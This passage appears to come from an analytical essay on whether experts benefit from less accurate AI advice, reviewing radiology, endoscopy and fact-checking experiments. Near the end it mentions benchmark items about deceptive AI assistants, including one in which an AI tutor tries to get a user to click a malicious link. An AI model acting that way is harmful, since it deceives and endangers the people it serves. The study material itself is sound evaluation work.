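Studies that also measure experts without advice are more informative. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its unaided level. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without a model's markings. When the model had falsely marked an aneurysm, seeing the markings reduced the share of readings that correctly rated the scan as unremarkable from 63% to 23% among inexperienced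 readers, and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced ones. The share stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so false markings may affect very experienced readers somewhat more than this result suggests.

Whether advice helps overall also depends on how often experts give up a right answer for a wrong one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the model's recommendations by one category, so that they were wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed the altered advice in 36% of cases. When they gave their own reading first, they changed it to match the altered advice in 34% of cases.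 The least experienced radiologists followed the altered advice more often than the most experienced, who still followed it about 30% of the time.

These rates are higher than the 20% that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets, and they would be a serious problem with a weaker model. A clinician who accepts 34% of wrong advice would, by the break-even ratio, have to accept more than about 64% of right advice to gain from the distinct model described earlier. Such a clinician can't gain from the similar model, because accepting all of its right advice would correct 2 errors, while accepting 34% of its wrong advice would cause about 3.

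The real rate at a given hospital could be much lower or higher. The Milan experiment had only six radiologists, half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the researchers chose alterations that would be hard to notice. An expert who knows a model is weak may also be more suspicious of it than these radiologists were.

### When the expert stops looking

Everything so far assumes that experts gather the same evidence with a model's advice as they would without it. If they look less carefully because they have the advice, they gain the model's information but may miss evidence they would have found alone. The guarantee that advice can't make an ideal reasoner do worse doesn't apply then, because it assumes the expert still has that evidence.

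In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without help, then assessed them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the system was wrong on 28 of them, missing a cancer in 14 and marking something harmless in the other 14.

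On cancers the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the system to 39% with it. They also fixed their eyes on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the system failed to highlight the right area.

But when the system marked something harmless, the readers did better than before, with median specificity rising from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that the system marked in three places, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on their own, but only two did with the system's help. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Wrong advice of this kind can still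 contain useful information, which we miss if we count it simply as wrong.

If we treat these medians as averages, accuracy on the 28 mammograms fell from about 46% to 39%. The loss of sensitivity is more worrying than this fall in accuracy suggests, because a missed cancer usually matters more than an unnecessary recall. However, the system may not be responsible for the whole change. All the readers worked without it first, and if they had become less willing to recall women by the second round, that would also have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. The readers also had little experience with AI, and the researchers call the study a pilot.

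The missed cancers suggest that an expert can't safely use a weak model just by being sceptical of its answers. Scepticism can help the expert dismiss a mark that looks wrong, but it doesn't help them find a cancer the model left unmarked. To guard against these misses, they have to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the model.

### Is it worse to ignore weak advice or to trust it too much?

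An expert who always follows a weaker model's advice becomes only as accurate as the model. Ignoring the advice leaves the expert's accuracy unchanged but gives up the chance to improve.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the model's evidence too little weight can't by itself make decisions worse, as long as the expert weighs their own evidence correctly and accounts for what the two sources share. An expert who underweights the model sometimes keeps an answer they should change, but they only change answers that an ideal reasoner would also change. Giving the model too much weight can make decisions worse, because the expert may switch answers when the evidence only justifies being slightly less confident.

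Underweighting can even help an expert who neglects correlation. In the example with a model of precision 0.5 and an overlap of 0.67, full weight raised the expert's error from 0.500 to 0.507. If the expert gave the model only 26% of that weight, like the radiologists, the error would instead fall to 0.487, close to the ideal reasoner's 0.483. At an overlap of 0.45, the same caution would cost almost nothing, since the error would be 0.474 instead of 0.472. (The 26% comes from yes-or-no diagnoses, so applying it to an estimated quantity is only an illustration.)

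The radiologists still missed a large possible gain by underweighting their model, which was more accurate than most of them. Their caution also didn't stop them from moving in the wrong direction on about a fifth of their readings. With a strong model, underreliance can be a worse mistake than overreliance.

When advice doesn't help an expert, it is also hard to tell whether the expert ignored it or had nothing to learn from it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The specialists may have rejected good suggestions or already thought of them. A hospital could find out by recording each specialist's diagnosis before showing them the model's, then counting how often the model was right and the specialist was wrong.

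An expert who doesn't know how reliable a weaker model is, or how much their errors overlap, is usually safer giving its advice too little weight than too much. But a hospital can't expect its experts to stay cautious without help. Dratsch and colleagues needed only ten correct suggestions to get experts to follow wrong ones afterward, and a clinician who agrees with a 73% accurate model on most scans will see it be right far more than ten times in an ordinary day.

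## What have experiments with less accurate models found?

On average, people in experiments have done better with advice from a less accurate model than they did alone, but they have gained less from such models than from models more accurate than themselves. There is little evidence about experts. In the best clinical studies, the model was only a few points less accurate than the clinicians, and in some it may have been at least as accurate.

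### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covered 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The papers reported 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Many experiments tested several versions of a task or of the advice, so the meta-analysis included 370 comparisons.

The experiments measured success in different ways, such as accuracy, size of error or quality. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every comparison to Hedges' *g*:

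*g* = *J* × (average score with the model − average baseline score) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If clinicians' accuracies had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a *g* of 0.46 would be a gain of about 3.7 points. But when each person judges only a few cases, chance makes the scores vary more, and the same gain gives a smaller *g*, so there is no general way to convert the averages below into percentage points.

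On average, people with a model's help did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When the model was better alone, people with its help did worse than the model (*g* = −0.54). When people were better alone, as they were in 121 of the 370 comparisons, they did better with the model's help (*g* = 0.46, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.66).

Compared with people working alone, the gain was 0.74 with stronger models and 0.40 with weaker ones. Weaker models look like the better advisers in the figures above only because the baseline there is the model alone when the model is stronger, and the person alone when the model is weaker.

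The 0.40 and the 0.46 estimate the same effect from the same 121 comparisons, since a team that beats the person also beats a model weaker than the person. They differ because each comes from a regression that also includes the other 249 comparisons. The safer figure to quote is probably 0.39 (interval 0.20 to 0.58), which Vaccaro and colleagues got when they analysed the 121 separately.

Even 0.39 may be too high, because journals may have been more likely to publish experiments in which advice helped. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias in gains over whichever did better alone, the person or the model. They did find signs of it in gains over the person alone, where less precise experiments tended to report larger gains. When the model is less accurate than the person, these two gains are the same, so the first result doesn't settle whether the 121 comparisons here are biased.

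The 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, which shares almost no experiments with the earlier one, is less encouraging. In experiments that also measured the model alone, people with a model's help did much better than people alone when the model outperformed people, but not when people outperformed the model. This is consistent with a small gain from weaker models, but it doesn't confirm the earlier result.

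In some of the experiments included in the averages, people did worse with a model's help. In one from the 2024 meta-analysis, people who summarised posts on their own scored 5.8 out of 7, and the model alone scored 4.7. People who edited the model's summaries scored 5.5, so starting from a weaker draft made their work worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people can gain from a model less accurate than themselves because people who are better than a model overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment on photographs of birds. People alone were 81% accurate, the model alone was 73% accurate, and people with the model were 90% accurate.

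### The bird photographs

MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article for managers about the meta-analysis, repeats this example and describes classifying birds as requiring specialised expertise. But the participants were crowdworkers, and the "model" was a set of answers the researchers had fixed in advance.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment with three groups of about 25 people. Each person sorted 30 photographs into 10 species. One group worked alone. Another saw an answer for each photograph, supposedly from an AI model. The third saw the same answers and, on 10 of the photographs, a warning that the model often confused two of the species.

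The researchers chose the model's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary photographs, but on only 3 of the 10 that showed easily confused birds (two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker). The model was right on 22 of the 30 photographs overall, or 73%, but the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate.

Only the group with warnings did significantly better than people working alone, by about 8 points (95% interval 0 to 16), so the 90% in the meta-analysis must describe this group. People who saw the model's answers without warnings had no significant gain overall, and on the woodpeckers they did worse than people working alone.

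The size of the gain is about what we would expect if people simply obeyed the warnings. Someone who followed the model on the 20 ordinary photographs would get 19 right. If they were 81% accurate on the other 10, they would get about 8 more right, for a total of 27 out of 30, or 90%. (People were probably less accurate than that on the easily confused birds, so some of them must have done better elsewhere.)

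This is some evidence against the hypothesis that people who are more accurate than a model know when to trust it. The people who got no warnings were also more accurate than the model, but they followed its advice and made mistakes that people working alone avoided. The researchers knew when to trust the model and passed this on through the warnings. But people were told that the model was 90% accurate when it was 73% accurate, which gave them a reason to trust it too much. Advice without warnings might work better if people were told the model's real accuracy.

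Cabrera and colleagues ran the same experiment with satellite images, which people classified with about 90% accuracy on their own. The model was 17 percentage points less accurate. Participants made fewer mistakes on the ordinary images when they had the model's answers, but neither the answers nor the warnings improved overall accuracy. The researchers point out that people this accurate had little room to improve and could spot the model's failures without being warned.

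### Seven clinical studies

Clinicians are closer to the main case. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven studies in which medical professionals diagnosed cases before and after getting a model's advice:

- 12 radiologists classified 120 knee lesions on MRI scans.
- 21 medical professionals classified 20 recordings of heart rhythm (ECGs).
- 7 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays.
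- 274 medical professionals took part in three studies of endoscopy, the examination of the gut with a camera. Each had 30 cases, and the questions were about possible bleeding, inflammation of the small bowel, and ulcerative colitis.
- 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions.

Campagner and colleagues give the number of readings in each reliance pattern, so we can calculate how often clinicians accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. The last two columns compare the ratio of these two rates with the break-even ratio, which is the number of readings only the clinician got right divided by the number only the model got right.

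| Study | Clinician alone | Model alone | Clinician with advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
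| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Possible bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Synergy appeared in the three studies where the clinicians were more accurate than the model, and in none of the other four. As in the meta-analysis, this is mostly because synergy is measured against whichever is more accurate alone, the clinicians or the model. Clinicians did better with advice than without it in all seven studies, but in the four with a stronger model, they still did worse than the model alone.

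In the table, clinicians who were more accurate than the model were not consistently better at judging its advice. The ratios were 1.5, 2.1 and 8.1 in the studies with a weaker model, and ranged from 1.7 to 2.8 in those with a stronger one. The clinicians who assessed ulcerative colitis were the most accurate on their own but the worst at telling right advice from wrong.

In the other four studies, which found no synergy, clinicians seem to have fallen short of the model mainly by sticking to their own mistakes. They rejected between 59% and 84% of right advice, while accepting at most 15% of wrong advice. Campagner and colleagues instead blame the lack of synergy on a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it.

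That caution would be more useful with a weaker model. The distinct model from earlier is right on 8 scans that our 80%-accurate clinician gets wrong, and wrong on 15 that the clinician gets right. If the clinician accepted its advice at the rates in the ECG study, they would correct about 3.3 errors and make about 2.2 new ones. At the rates in the ulcerative colitis study, they would correct 2.7 errors and make 3.3 new ones, and so become less accurate.

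### How the endoscopists used a weaker model

The colorectal study is the largest of the seven. Only the model was right on 1,078 readings, and the endoscopists adopted its answer on 827 of them. Only the endoscopists were right on 1,494, and they abandoned their answer on 540 of those. On these readings, the advice therefore corrected 287 more errors than it caused, which raised overall accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. The total gain was 3.4 points, and the rest came from readings on which both had been right or both wrong.

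Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, describe how the endoscopists did this. The task was to say whether each lesion was an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. As a clip played, the system's label could switch between "adenoma", "non-adenoma" and two messages that gave no diagnosis. The system showed no confidence score, but the endoscopists appear to have treated a steady label as a confident one. Its diagnosis was right 67% of the time when they judged its confidence to be very low, and 91% of the time when they judged it to be very high. When their diagnosis in the first session had differed from the system's, they switched to the system's 28% of the time if they judged its confidence to be very low, and 89% of the time if they judged it to be very high.

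This is good evidence that experts can pick out the better advice, but it is less clear that the advice came from a weaker model. The 73% figure counts the system as wrong whenever an endoscopist found its output uncertain or didn't notice it. That happened on about 1,500 of 10,584 readings, more than half of the system's supposed errors. When the endoscopists did see a definite diagnosis, it was right 85% of the time. Reverberi and colleagues also had software interpret the same display. By that measure, the system was 79.3% accurate even with uncertain outputs counted as errors, compared with 76.8% for the endoscopists.

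So the system was either 4 points less accurate than the endoscopists or 2.5 points more accurate, depending on who read its screen. The scoring also affects the reliance rates, because the system can't mislead anyone when it gives no diagnosis. The endoscopists therefore probably accepted more than 36% of the advice that was definite and wrong.

The other two studies with weaker models have different problems. On the spinal X-rays, the orthopaedists were right on 227 readings and the model on 224, so they were about equally accurate. The 9-point gain also comes from only 12 images, so it could depend heavily on which images the researchers chose.

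In the remaining case, ulcerative colitis, the gap was clear but under 3 points. The clinicians switched to the model's answer on 315 of 4,336 readings, and 174 of those switches (55%) were right. If the switches were independent and equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because many clinicians judged the same 30 cases.

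### A study of a poorly functioning model

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) chose a model that had done well in the laboratory but poorly on images from a hospital. By their count, it was right on 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands, or 57.1%. Nine showed pathology, so answering "normal" every time would have scored the same.

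The participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each got three examinations at random. For every image, they said whether they saw a pathology, then looked at a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model and answered again. After the last image in an examination, they saw the model's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage, then gave a final answer.

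| Qualified radiographers' accuracy | Before advice | After heat map | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 57.4% | 57.5% | 64.9% |
| Model right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Model wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The qualified radiographers gained 7.5 points overall, but lost 4.3 on the examinations the model got wrong. Students gained 4.4 points overall and lost 9.6 on those examinations.

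The model was wrong mostly on examinations where the radiographers did well, and right on those where they struggled. We would expect the opposite if the same cases were hard for both. This is about the most favourable pattern a poor model could have, but it may be due to chance, as there were only 21 examinations.

One reason to doubt the overall gain is that participants judged single images before the advice, but their final answers were about whole examinations. A fracture may be visible in only one of several images, so a whole examination could be easier to judge even without a model. The radiographers' results fit this explanation, since nearly all of their improvement was on examinations with a pathology, where accuracy rose from 68.4% to 84.8%. On normal examinations, it rose from 49.2% to 49.9%.

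Rainey and colleagues collected a better baseline but left it out of the analysis. Just before revealing the model's diagnosis, they showed participants all the images again and asked for an overall judgement. The participants had already seen the heat maps by then, but comparing these judgements with the final ones would show what the diagnosis itself added.

The other reason is that the model may not have been less accurate than the radiographers. The paper says the model was right on 12 examinations and wrong on 9, but the statistical tests use 13 and 8, and only those numbers reproduce the radiographers' averages. If the model was right on 13, its accuracy was 61.9%, which is 4.5 percentage points higher than the radiographers' accuracy before advice.

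### Would a second look have been enough?

In all these clinical studies, people judged the same cases twice and had the advice only the second time. Some of them would have improved without it, because they looked more carefully or had become better at the task.

The seven studies contain a clue about how much this matters. When the clinician and the model were both wrong at first, the clinician can't have reached the right answer by copying the model. In the four studies with stronger models, this kind of correction almost never happened. Clinicians corrected 9 of 1,082 shared mistakes, or less than 1%. In the three studies with weaker models, they corrected far more:

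| Study | Shared mistakes corrected | Shared right answers spoiled | Net effect on accuracy | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 10 of 14 | 16 of 177 | −2.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Ulcerative colitis | 52 of 234 | 15 of 2,948 | +0.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Colorectal lesions | 245 of 1,371 | 173 of 6,637 | +0.7 points | 3.4 points |

More than half of the gain in the ulcerative colitis study therefore came from readings on which the model had not given the right answer, compared with a fifth in the colorectal study. In the spinal X-ray study, changes to answers that the expert and the model had both given lowered accuracy, so they can't explain the gain.

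Only in the three studies that showed synergy did clinicians often change their minds for some reason other than the model's answer. The model may still have influenced them in other ways. The orthopaedists may have learned something from its images, and an uncertain label could have prompted an endoscopist to think again. But the clinicians could also have changed their minds because they looked a second time.

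In the colorectal study, every endoscopist classified the clips unaided first, then again at least two weeks later with the system's label visible from the start. Anyone who classifies 504 clips twice will classify some of them differently the second time. These random changes wouldn't raise average accuracy, but they would add to both the corrected and the induced errors, so the acceptance rates of 77% and 36% partly reflect ordinary inconsistency. Practice could also have raised accuracy in the second reading.

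A control group of clinicians who read the cases twice without advice would separate these effects. The researchers would subtract this group's improvement from that of the clinicians who got advice. It would be more efficient to make the comparison within each clinician, by having everyone read all the cases alone and later reread them, with advice on a random half.

The colorectal study was large enough that, if half of its 10,584 second readings had been unaided, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 2 points. This estimate treats the readings as independent. With advice, the endoscopists went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 17% of clips, and the estimate assumes they would have done so half as often without it.

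### Simulated models, lay participants and missing feedback

Five of the seven clinical studies used a simulated model, as did the bird experiment and 65 of the 370 comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis. Simulation lets researchers set a model's accuracy exactly, but they also have to choose which cases it gets wrong. That choice determines how many of the expert's errors the model can correct and how easily the expert can recognise the model's mistakes, so the researchers may unintentionally decide the result. To avoid this, they could show experts a real model's recorded answers for consecutive patients, unchanged.

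Many of the experiments also provide little evidence about experts. Crowdworkers supplied 164 of the 370 comparisons, and they are less able to catch a model's mistakes because they know less. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI than other participants, so experiments on them may understate what experts gain. But experts may also make fewer mistakes for a weak model to correct. Only experiments with experts can settle this, and the experts should work on their usual kind of case with their usual equipment. In the radiography study, 40 of the 94 participants looked at the X-rays on a phone and only 3 used a diagnostic workstation.

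Most experiments gave people little chance to learn when a model was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback, and none compared people who got it with people who didn't.

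Compared with the better party alone, teams scored 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger when the model also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. However, these figures compare different experiments, and the intervals are wide. Giving feedback to a random half of the participants would test its effect more directly. The results may not carry over to hospitals, where such feedback is rare.

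### Do the counts add up?

The number of readings in a study should equal the number of readers multiplied by the number of cases. For several of the seven clinical studies, it doesn't:

| Study | Readers × cases | Readings in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 × 120 = 1,440 | 1,548 |
| ECG | 21 × 20 = 420 | 840 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 × 12 = 84 | 288 |
| Colorectal lesions | 21 × 504 = 10,584 | 10,580 |

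The original colorectal paper confirms the figure of 10,584, so only four readings are missing there. The ECG total is exactly double what it should be, perhaps because each reader judged every recording under two conditions. The X-ray total is more than three times what it should be and isn't a multiple of seven, so it can't consist of equal numbers of readings from seven orthopaedists. Campagner and colleagues don't say how many of the 274 endoscopy participants took part in each of the three studies, so those studies' totals can't be checked this way.

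If every reading had been counted the same number of times, the percentages would still be right, and only the number of readings would be overstated. If some readings had been counted more often than others, the percentages could be wrong too. This matters most for the X-rays, which show by far the largest gain of the seven. Publishing one row of data for every reading would let anyone recount them, as Reverberi and colleagues have done for the colorectal study.

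### Choosing the accuracy gap in advance

In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues sorted the comparisons by whether the people or the model had turned out to be more accurate, a factor they had not registered before collecting the data. Nobody had randomly assigned people to a weaker or stronger model. Tasks on which people beat a model probably differ from other tasks in many ways, any of which could affect how useful advice is.

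Sorting experiments by measured accuracy also introduces a bias against weaker models. If the people working alone score well by luck, their experiment is more likely to be placed in the group where people were more accurate than the model. The same luck makes the people with advice look worse by comparison, which would make the estimated gain of 0.39 too small.

To measure the effect of the accuracy gap itself, researchers would have to control the gap. They could give the same experts advice from several models, randomly assigned to comparable sets of cases, with gaps of perhaps 3, 7 and 15 points. They would also need pairs of models that are equally accurate but differ in how much their mistakes overlap with the experts', because otherwise a larger gap might just mean that the model can correct fewer errors. Li and Steyvers did something similar when they varied an adviser's accuracy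 and its confidence signal separately, though they used simulated advisers and coloured dots. A study of clinicians could use the same design with saved answers from real models, including older versions that a hospital has already replaced.

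## Does it matter what the model shows the expert?

In most experiments so far, the expert saw the model's answer, sometimes with a confidence score or a heat map. A model can instead show the evidence for its answer, such as a quotation from a reliable source, and leave the expert to reach a conclusion.

The best evidence on what to show the expert comes from models that were more accurate than people overall. Such a model can still be less accurate than people on the cases where its confidence is low. If an organisation accepts the model's high-confidence answers and sends the other cases to its staff, the staff will get the cases where the model is least reliable. Better models therefore don't eliminate the problem of advice from a less accurate model, as long as people remain more accurate on some of the cases sent to them.

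### Sending people the cases where the model is unsure

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

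The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted outputs and took the most common label as the model's answer. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this label, so it could range from 50% to 100%.

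The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website for paid studies. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts, so this wasn't a test of experts. Without help, the average rater was right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of the raters who judged each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, and the model was right 87.7% of the time.

Jain and colleagues then combined the two by using the model's label when its confidence was above 62% and the raters' majority label otherwise. This left 280 sentences to the raters, on which the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority 71.3%. On the other 1,638, those figures work out to about 92% and 82%. Both were less accurate on the sentences where the model was unsure, but the model's accuracy fell by about 32 points and the majority's by only about 11.

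Routing raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is small because people's 11-point advantage applies to only 15% of the sentences. This estimate may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. But other cut-offs below 74% also beat the model alone.

### Nine forms of assistance

The model had already searched the web for those 280 sentences, so its work might still help the people who had to judge them. To test this, the researchers gave nine groups of raters different parts of the model's output and left a tenth group unaided. One group saw only the search results. Another saw the search results and the evidence, a short list of word-for-word quotations with links. Six groups saw some combination of the model's reasoning, its label and its confidence. The ninth saw a "debate" made of two full outputs,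 one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The researchers warned every assisted group that the information could be misleading.

The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters for the main forms, split by whether the model's label was right. Figures marked "about" are estimates from other numbers in the paper.

| What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 sentences |
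|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | about 71% | about 65% | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Label and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Evidence, reasoning and label | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, label and confidence | 84% | about 47% | about 69% |
| Debate | about 69% | about 58% | 64.9% |

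Only search results with evidence raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. They raised accuracy by 8 points on sentences the model had labelled correctly and did no detectable harm on the rest. Adding the model's reasoning and label increased that gain to 15 points, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points on sentences the model had labelled incorrectly. Averaged over all 280 sentences, the gain adds about 9 points to accuracy and the loss subtracts about 6.5.

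How often the model is right determines which of these two forms is better. If raters behaved the same way on other sentences, the reasoning and label would be worth adding once the model was right on more than about 74% of them. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller forms did better than evidence alone where the model was more confident. A hospital that chose an interface by testing it on all its scans could therefore pick the wrong one for the scans on which its model is unsure.

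### Why evidence worked better than answers

Raters who saw a label could finish without checking anything, but those who saw only quotations had to reach their own verdict. A quotation can also be useful even when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The quotations apparently helped because the model had already picked out the relevant passages. Working longer doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the raters who saw only search results spent the most time on each sentence and gained almost nothing.

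Showing the model's confidence didn't help, although an adviser with an informative confidence signal helped people a lot in the experiment with coloured dots. The routing rule had already removed most of the variation in the model's confidence, which was between 50% and 62% on all 280 sentences. A score that varies so little can hardly show a rater which labels to reject.

The case for showing evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The improvement over unaided raters had a *p*-value of 0.023, which wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for comparing nine forms of assistance. Raters shown evidence did significantly better than those shown the debate or the label with confidence, but not significantly better than those given any of the other six forms. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, raters scored 68.9% unaided and 72.4% with evidence, and the difference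 was no longer significant.

Jain and colleagues found no significant harm from showing the label alone, or from showing reasoning without a label, but this doesn't show that a label alone is safe. Raters who saw either form also did worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong, and in at least one case the estimated harm was nearly as large as from showing the label with the model's confidence.

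The bonus made unaided raters more accurate on the sentences the model got wrong, from about 61% to 67%, but it didn't stop raters from following wrong labels that came with reasoning. So a lack of effort doesn't fully explain why raters accepted convincing wrong answers.

### How practice changed the result

The researchers then repeated the condition in which people saw the evidence, to collect enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote. They opened it to everyone in their pool, including people who had taken part before. Routing the uncertain sentences to these raters gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 89.3% for the earlier routing to unaided raters.

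Those unaided raters had less practice, though, so the evidence may not deserve credit for the whole two-point difference. A later round made a fairer comparison, with new ratings from both assisted and unaided members of the same pool:

| Who judged the uncertain sentences | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| Unaided raters, first round | 89.3% |
| Unaided raters, later round | 90.3% |
| Raters with search results and evidence, later round | 90.5% |
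| Raters with evidence, reasoning and label, later round | 89.3% |
| Raters with all of these and confidence, later round | 88.9% |

In the later round, showing raters evidence added only 0.2 points, and the fuller forms of assistance made the combined system worse. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the average unaided rater was now right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%. Raters who saw everything, including the model's confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters.

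The model was the same throughout, but the accuracy gap on these sentences had doubled from about 7 points to about 14 as the raters improved. The same output that had once helped the average rater slightly now lowered their accuracy by about 4 points. Jain and colleagues attribute the raters' improvement to practice on this and similar tasks, although weaker raters may also have been less likely to come back.

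This is one of the few direct observations of what happens as the gap widens while the model and the cases stay the same. It is a reason to worry about giving experts a weak model's full output, because an experienced professional is probably more like the practised raters than the new ones. Assistance that helps in a short trial may also stop helping after a few months on the job.

### A model that is ahead even when it is unsure

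Routing by confidence beats the model alone only if people are more accurate than the model on the cases sent to them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among 1,886 questions on science, long texts, web research, logic puzzles and deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. The model was GPT-5-mini. The people were again online recruits without special expertise, who could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

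On the questions the researchers reserved for testing the routing rules, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points more than the model alone. The model was wrong and the majority right on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor indicator of which ones. On the questions about deceptive assistants, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

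Even on the 122 test questions with the lowest confidence, the model was more accurate than the average person, at 37.7% compared with 28.4%. People's accuracy rose to 38.3% when Xu and colleagues showed them the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

About two thirds of this gain came from questions the model answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it answered wrongly, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be chance. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's main answer was right and 61% when it was wrong.

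Xu and colleagues describe this as overreliance. But people didn't become less accurate on the questions the model got wrong, because they had few right answers to lose on those questions. Only the model was right in about 21% of judgements and only the person in about 12%, so by the break-even ratio, people could have gained even if they had accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice. An expert with a weaker model would have to accept right advice more readily than wrong advice to gain.

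A group of 20 low-confidence questions that required web research comes closer to the expert's situation, because the human majority was right on 9 of them and the model on 6. When people saw the model's two suggestions, their majority was right on only 6. The researchers also tried *subtask delegation*, in which the model breaks a question into steps, people supply the steps it is unsure about, and the model assembles the final answer. This method got 11 right.

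Whether the same model helped or harmed on the same questions thus seems to have depended on the form its help took, though with so few questions this is only a hint. If we average individual answers instead of taking majorities, the two suggestions raised accuracy slightly, from 31.7% to 36.7%, but delegation still did much better, at 49.2%.

Delegation suits questions that consist of separate lookups, such as finding a year and then who won an election in it, but it failed elsewhere. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and people had to say whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. The model divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none about the tutor. Delegation led to wrong answers on all the low-confidence deception questions. Over all 122 questions, it lowered the majority's accuracy from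 35.2% to 29.5%.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, revised both methods and tested them on 3,957 judgements, most of them relevant to the safety of AI systems. For example, raters had to say whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three raters judged each item, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

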